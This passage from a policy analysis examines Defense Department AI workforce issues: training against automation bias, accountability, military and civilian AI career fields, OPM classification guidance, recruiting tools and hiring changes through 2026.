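Letting people experience an automated aid's failures during training may reduce their overreliance on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced the aid's rare failures during training, and they later looked up significantly more information to check its advice. Recording what participants did was a much better measure than a satisfaction survey, but the sample was very small and the training did not eliminate the problem.

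The annual format also has problems. Cyber awareness training, the model for line 6.2.5, is a useful comparison because it also aims to make people pause before trusting something on a screen. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. They found no significant relationship between recently completing annual awareness training and falling for the fake emails. Lessons that appeared when someone clicked on a bad link made very little difference, and most people spent little time on them.

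The department should probably not expect much from an annual set of slides, although soldiers are not hospital staff and an AI course might hold people's attention better than one on phishing. A more promising course would have staff use GenAI.mil to draft a short report from documents in which instructors had planted errors, then show them what they had missed. To test the course, the department could introduce it in randomly chosen units a few months before the others and compare how many planted errors each group caught in a later exercise.

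Accountability may matter as much as course design. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The "responsible" principle already makes personnel answerable for the AI they use. A commander can apply it without a new course by asking whoever signs a report which figures they checked themselves.

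## Recruiting, career paths and retention

In the AI Education Strategy, the department assumed that it could not outbid industry for the best AI talent, so it would have to develop people it already had. But a good machine learning course also makes an engineer more attractive to other employers. The department accepted this and counted people who leave as a gain for the national workforce. The workforce tenet puts more emphasis on keeping them, since its goal combines training with strategies to recruit and retain.

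### Whether the two positions fit together

The department mostly keeps access to the technical skills of people who leave. An engineer who leaves for a defence contractor may go on building systems for the department, and one who joins the reserves can bring back what she learns in industry. Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues were told, for *The DOD’s Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (2021), that about a third of the members of one Army Reserve innovation command could count as AI talent.

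The argument works less well for responsible AI. Economists distinguish general training, which is useful to any employer, from training that is useful mainly to the employer who pays for it. A statistics course is general, but a course on how the "governable" principle applies to a targeting aid has little value outside defence. The second kind of training gives people hardly any extra reason to leave, but when they do, the department loses everything they learned and the country gains little from it.

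Departures also make training more expensive. Suppose the department trains 100 engineers and 10% of those remaining leave each year. After three years it still has 73 of them. If 30% leave each year, it has 34, and the training cost for each engineer it kept is more than twice as high.

### Two explanations of the shortage

Whether to spend money on hiring or on keeping people depends partly on why the department is short of AI staff. According to GAO, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2021 called the department's AI talent deficit one of the greatest impediments to the country being "AI-ready" by 2025. Congress had set up the commission to study AI's effect on security and defence.

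Gehlhaus and colleagues, writing for CSET six months later, argued that the department already employed more AI talent than its leaders realised, but did not identify it or use it well. They interviewed 31 people and analysed OPM data on 12 civilian occupations that probably included most of the relevant staff. About 157,000 people worked in those occupations in 2020, a fifth of the department's civilians. Their number had grown 12% since 2016, compared with 8% for the civilian workforce as a whole, and the number of computer scientists had grown 29%.

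These figures show that the department could recruit technical staff and had a large pool of people to search, but not how many of them could build or test an AI system. The 12 occupations include contracting, purchasing and mechanical engineering, and according to the study, nobody could say how many people in them had AI expertise. The growth figures are also net, so a rise in the number of computer scientists could mean that few left, or that the department hired fast enough to replace many who did.

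All the interviewees who were asked agreed that the department had more AI talent than it realised. This is weaker evidence than the unanimity suggests, because the researchers proposed the idea to them and had found interviewees through existing contacts and referrals. The interviews are better evidence of how talent goes to waste. Enlisted personnel who had taught themselves to code found few chances to use the skill, because officers got most of the places. The Army sent people to Carnegie Mellon University for master's degrees in data science, but it was unclear whether they would use the degree after their first assignment. Some of the military's approval deadlines fell after the university's application deadlines.

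The commission's claim is hard to test because the department had no count of its AI staff to compare with its needs. Both explanations could be true, since an organisation can have thousands of operations researchers who could learn machine learning and still lack people to lead a difficult project. But the Georgetown study makes a good case for fixing career paths early, because new recruits will probably meet the same obstacles as current staff.

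### Military career fields

Lines 6.1.3 to 6.1.5 deal with these obstacles. They cover military career fields with a route to promotion, civilian career fields that the department would propose to OPM, and new or reclassified posts.

Officers usually change assignments every two or three years, and several of the 2021 interviewees said they needed warfighting experience to be promoted. An officer who spends six years building AI systems may therefore fall behind colleagues who spent those years commanding troops. A dedicated career field could give her a series of related jobs and let her compete for promotion based on her technical work.

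The military services had made little progress on this by the time of CSET's follow-up. Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner (2023), in *DOD’s Emerging Digital Workforce*, interviewed more than 25 people from 16 organisations between October and December 2022, a few months after Hicks signed the pathway. They found the services moving further apart:

- The Marine Corps had paused its plans for an AI career field for more than two years.
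- The Space Force had paused a move towards assigning people by competency and gone back to traditional Air Force occupations.
- The Navy had created a robotics specialty for enlisted sailors, but expected it to have no more than a few hundred posts.
- The Army and Air Force were adding markers for digital skills to existing career fields.

Many interviewees had stopped asking for new career fields. One reason was that the services did not expect their total numbers to grow, so a new field would have to take posts from an old one. One interviewee said that even the Navy's robotics specialty had been "a fight".

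Some interviewees also worried that if AI had its own specialists, everyone else would feel less need to understand data or think about responsible uses. That would undermine the tenet's goal, which covers all members of the AI workforce. The concern is a reason to keep teaching everyone else, but not a strong reason to deny specialists a career path, because the department has cyber career fields and still requires everyone to take annual cybersecurity training.

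The interviews also give some idea of why people stay or leave. One interviewee said surveys had found that people stayed "not because of money, but because of the quality of work". In another organisation's survey, officers in one specialty were much more likely than their colleagues to name data access and IT as major reasons to leave. Other interviewees described laptops that could not connect to the department's networks for months, and mentors who could no longer advise them once they moved into technology. One officer was willing to risk his career to stay on an important digital project, but his community made him a department head instead.

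The study drew on only about 25 interviews, mostly with people on digital teams or leading workforce projects, so it cannot show how common these problems were or how many people left because of them. People in such jobs may also be more frustrated than average. Still, remedies for several of the complaints, such as a working laptop or an extra year in the same job, cost less than matching industry salaries.

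### Civilian occupations and posts

The department could propose a civilian AI career field, but only OPM could create a federal occupation. Congress had told OPM to establish an AI occupation, or update an existing one, by June 2022, the month Hicks signed the pathway. OPM officials told GAO that they had found AI work in many occupations and decided that neither one AI occupation nor several would suit agencies' different needs.

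Instead, OPM issued guidance on classifying AI jobs on 29 April 2024. Hinton (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, allowed agencies to add "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in brackets to the title of an existing occupation. A post could become "Computer Scientist (Artificial Intelligence)", for example. Work counts as AI work if it meets four tests:

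1. It fits OPM's definition of AI work.
2. The employee does it regularly and continuously.
3. It takes up at least 25% of the employee's time.
4. It needs higher-level AI knowledge and skills, which the agency would require when hiring.

The bracketed title has a stricter time test, requiring the person to spend more than half their time on AI work. A meteorologist who spends two days a week on machine learning forecasts could meet the 25% test but not qualify for the title. OPM's definition also centres on designing and developing systems, so it suits an engineer better than an ethics specialist who assesses systems others have built.

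The guidance makes AI jobs easier to label and advertise but does not give civilians their own career ladder. A separate occupation might not have helped much either. OPM created one for data scientists in 2021, but a year later people interviewed by Gehlhaus and colleagues said that organisations rarely used it and still had trouble recruiting. Several organisations planned to keep hiring under older occupations and tagging the AI jobs.

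Moving a civilian post to a new occupation could also take years, so managers often hired AI staff into whatever funded post was vacant and then gave them different work. In the 2021 study, some civilians with AI skills did not know which post they formally held. Hiring this way is faster, but counts of AI staff by occupation then miss them.

### Recruiting tools

For its 2023 audit, GAO asked officials how they recruited AI personnel. The main tools were as follows.

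| Tool | What it offers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Faster civilian hiring, without some of the usual competitive steps | OPM must find a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, though Congress has also given the department its own powers |
| Special pay | Higher pay for some civilian employees | Allowed only in circumstances set by law |
| Direct commission | Entry as an officer for people with relevant training or experience | Rank up to colonel, or captain in the Navy |
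| Student loan repayment | Payments on a civilian employee's student loans | At least three years' service; the Air Force offers up to $30,000 for three years |
| Scholarship for service | Full tuition, an annual stipend and internships for students in 24 technical disciplines | One year of civilian work for each year of funding |

Officials also mentioned telework and regional offices. The Army Research Laboratory has sites in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Texas, so some recruits can work for it without moving across the country.

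Loan repayment and scholarships come closest to reconciling the AI Education Strategy with the tenet, because recipients commit to stay in return for the money. The department could attach similar commitments to its most expensive AI courses. However, a commitment only delays departure, and $10,000 a year may not matter much to someone a technology company wants to hire. A commitment would work best if the person spent it working on AI projects and had a good job to move to afterwards.

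GAO described these tools but did not measure how many AI staff each one attracted. Most of them are for recruiting staff, but special pay can also be used to retain them, since one of the laws GAO cited authorises retention bonuses.

### The human capital plan

Federal rules require an agency's human capital plan, which sets out how it will manage its civilian workforce, to support its strategic plan. GAO found that the department's plans did not match. The strategic plan included an objective to speed up AI adoption, and the annual performance plan listed AI expertise and literacy as a major management challenge, but the human capital plan mentioned neither. It also used the terms "innovation workforce" and "digital talent" for groups that included AI staff, while the other two plans referred to "critical technology areas".

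Some of the military services were basing their own workforce plans on the department's. Because the human capital plan did not mention speeding up AI adoption, a personnel office that followed it could easily have given AI hiring a low priority.

The department fixed part of the problem in its plan for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which included pilots for recruiting AI staff. GAO cited higher application rates among internally qualified candidates and a shorter time to hire as the measures of success. These are useful but don't show whether the new staff stayed. In September 2025, GAO still rated its recommendation as only partially addressed because the department's plans used inconsistent terms.

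### Cuts and new schemes since 2025

In April 2024 the department planned to make 2,500 AI hires that year and more than 9,000 the next, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). Other federal agencies expected to make at least 500 by the end of fiscal year 2025. The department probably defined "AI hire" broadly, since its total of more than 11,500 is about two-thirds of the rough estimate of 17,500 existing positions for AI, data, software and some cyber specialists.

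The civilian hiring freeze began in February 2025, early in the year for which the department had planned the larger group. That month it also announced plans to cut its civilian workforce by 5% to 8%. The Defense Digital Service, a rapid response team of engineers, data scientists and designers within CDAO, lost nearly all its staff to resignations that spring. The cuts were not aimed at AI, but the department took seven months to exempt its cyber framework positions from the freeze, and a good candidate could have taken another job in that time.

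The military services have returned to the idea of technical careers. In June 2025 the Army directly commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They could keep their civilian jobs. This avoids the pay gap but creates a risk of conflicts of interest when their companies sell to the military. In December 2025 the Army created a career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning, and invited serving officers to apply from January 2026.

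The new Army field is the clearest match for the pathway's line on military careers. Its value will depend on promotion boards. One officer told Gehlhaus and colleagues that a candidate gets "a 13 second consideration", which leaves little time to appreciate an unusual technical record. A field for officers also does not directly help enlisted soldiers, who wanted far more coding opportunities than were available in the 2021 study.

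The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, approved a plan to recruit, train and retain AI professionals in April 2026, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Building Up AI Workforce* (2026). The plan includes faster hiring, a search for competitive financial incentives, and matching candidates with important projects. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* also describes a proposed dual-track career model, which would let AI professionals advance as technical experts. The Air Force was already looking into a "tech track" at the time of the 2023 study. The plan would also include Guard and Reserve members with specialist civilian experience, so the Air Force could benefit somewhat from people who had left for industry.

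The department is also changing how it hires for cybersecurity. According to Vincent, Gorak said in November 2026 that it would test candidates on the tasks a job requires instead of relying on degrees and years of experience. Candidates would work under a strict time limit, with AI to help them. The same approach could help self-taught coders move into AI jobs. A timed exercise would be less suitable for choosing an ethics specialist, who may need to spend weeks questioning developers and reading test results.

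Gorak also said the cyber workforce was 24,000 people short, about a tenth of its total. That is the closest thing to a recent official figure on the problem, but it is not a retention rate. It covers far more than AI staff, and it may include posts the department never filled as well as posts people left. Neither GAO's audit nor the 2023 Georgetown study gives a retention rate for AI staff. Once the department has coded the AI work roles, it could publish the share of people in each role who are still there three years later, with separate figures for those whose training it paid for.
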